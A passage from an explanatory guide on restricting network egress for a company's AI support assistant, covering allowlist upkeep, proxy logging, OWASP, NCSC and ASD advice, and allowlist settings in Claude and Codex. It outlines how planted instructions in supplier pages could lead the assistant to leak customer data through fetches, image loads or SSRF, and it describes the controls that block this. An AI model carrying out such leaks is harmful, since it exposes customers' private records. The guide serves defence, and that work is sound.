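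Suppose the pump supplier moves its recall notices to a new host, and an employee reports that the assistant can no longer find them. The support team asks for an exception, and a security engineer from another team checks the host and approves this entry:

```yaml
host: recalls.pumps.example
component: loader
reason: supplier moved its recall notices here
owner: support documentation team
approved: 2026-11-16
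expires: 2027-02-16
```

*Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends keeping the list in version control next to the agent's code, so that colleagues review each new destination and can later see who added it. The company also gives temporary entries an expiry date. A program builds the proxy's list from the entries every day and leaves out any that have expired. It warns the owner two weeks before an entry expires, and the owner must give a current reason to renew it. The company also removes permanent entries that no component has used for 90 days, unless their owner can explain a rare need for them.

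Removing an allowlist entry blocks new connections, but an encrypted connection that is already open may continue, so the proxy should close any open connections to the removed host. Passages from the site also remain in the corpus. If the company removed the host because of an attack, it has to delete those passages too.

The proxy log should show which component made each request, when, to which host, and which rule allowed or blocked it. *Egress Control for AI Agents* advises recording a full request body only when the proxy blocks the request or someone turns on full logging for an investigation. These bodies can contain customer details, so the company limits access to the log and deletes the bodies after a fixed period.

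The guide contains no measurements of upkeep or blocked legitimate work. The closest evidence is the *Permission Denied* experiment, but its coding agents did very different work. The support company can collect its own figures by counting how many refusals per 100 conversations lead to an approved exception and measuring how long employees wait for one. If the wait is long, employees will probably paste supplier pages into their questions, which bypasses the loader's checks.

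### What official guidance would add

OWASP (2026) published its latest Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. The ranking gives a community vote three times the weight of incident data, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Prompt injection came first, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Few recorded incidents could also mean that attackers seldom try or that victims don't notice, so the company cannot use the ranking to estimate how often to expect an attack.

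OWASP's design advice holds either way. It tells developers to assume that planted instructions will eventually get past the model, and to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach. Several entries on the list correspond to parts of the support assistant:

| OWASP entry | Advice or risk | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | Tool arguments and logs can leak data as well as answers | The fetch tool accepts only recorded addresses, and logs normally omit request bodies |
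| Excessive agency | Give the model few tools, with few functions and permissions | The tool server can only read a record |
| Unbounded consumption | Set quotas and restrict network access with a sandbox | Every component has request limits, and all except the browser run on isolated networks |
| Improper output handling | Output can trigger image loading or server-side request forgery (SSRF) | The CSP blocks outside images, and the proxy checks numeric addresses |

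HackerDNA reports that OWASP also recommends checking before deployment for Willison's lethal trifecta, the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The support assistant would meet all three conditions if it could read customer records and supplier pages and fetch any address. Turning off the fetch tool after a record lookup, together with the CSP, blocks outside communication when it would be most dangerous.

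Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on AI agents on August 20, 2026. As Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports, it recommends denying connections by default where possible and using allowlists or proxies that understand the service for the connections an agent needs. It also warns against relying only on safeguards in the model or agent framework. The support assistant follows this advice, but the NCSC also recommends several things that the design still lacks:

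- The assistant needs its own identity and short-lived credentials. The tool server could use a login that expires at the end of each conversation, instead of a permanent password.
- Staff need a way to stop the assistant at once. A single proxy rule could refuse all requests, including those to the model provider, and close existing connections. The test plan should include it.
- A named person should be responsible for the assistant and able to use that rule.

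According to DIGIT, the NCSC considers an isolated, disconnected environment the most robust choice for particularly high-risk work. The support company could move closer to this by removing the fetch tool and relying on nightly copies, but it could then learn about a recall up to a day late.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), published jointly with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, strongly recommends handling the risks of agents within an organization's existing security practice. This is fairly easy here, because the company's network team probably already runs proxies and reviews firewall changes. NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, considers it mandatory for agentic applications to block outbound traffic except to known-good locations.

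### Settings in Claude and Codex

The company's engineers may use Claude or Codex to maintain the assistant, and these products have their own allowlists. PromptArmor gave the menu locations for these allowlists in May 2026, so some may have moved since.

| Product | Where to find the list |
|---|---|
| Claude chat | Organization → Capabilities → Code Execution → Allow Network Egress → Domain Allowlist |
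| Claude Code, local | Organization → Claude Code → Managed Settings, under `sandbox.network.allowedDomains` |
| Claude Code, cloud | Environments → Cloud → Add Cloud Environment → Network Access, with organization-wide controls under Claude Code → Worker Defaults |
| Codex, local | Policies and Configurations → `managed_config.toml`, with `mode = "limited"` in the workspace's network section and domain rules in its `domains` subsection |
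| Codex, cloud | Environments → Create Environment → Codex Execution → Agent Internet Access → On → Domain Allowlist |

Engineers need package registries to build the assistant, but the assistant doesn't need them once it is running. *Egress Control for AI Agents* advises making registries available only during a build. So the company can allow registry downloads in the coding agent's environment, keep customer records out of that environment, and leave the registry off the support assistant's lists. Since the coding products don't read those lists, each exception also has to specify the product it applies to. The engineers should also run the direct connection and redirect tests from inside each coding product, because an allowlist can have no effect when the sandbox is turned off.
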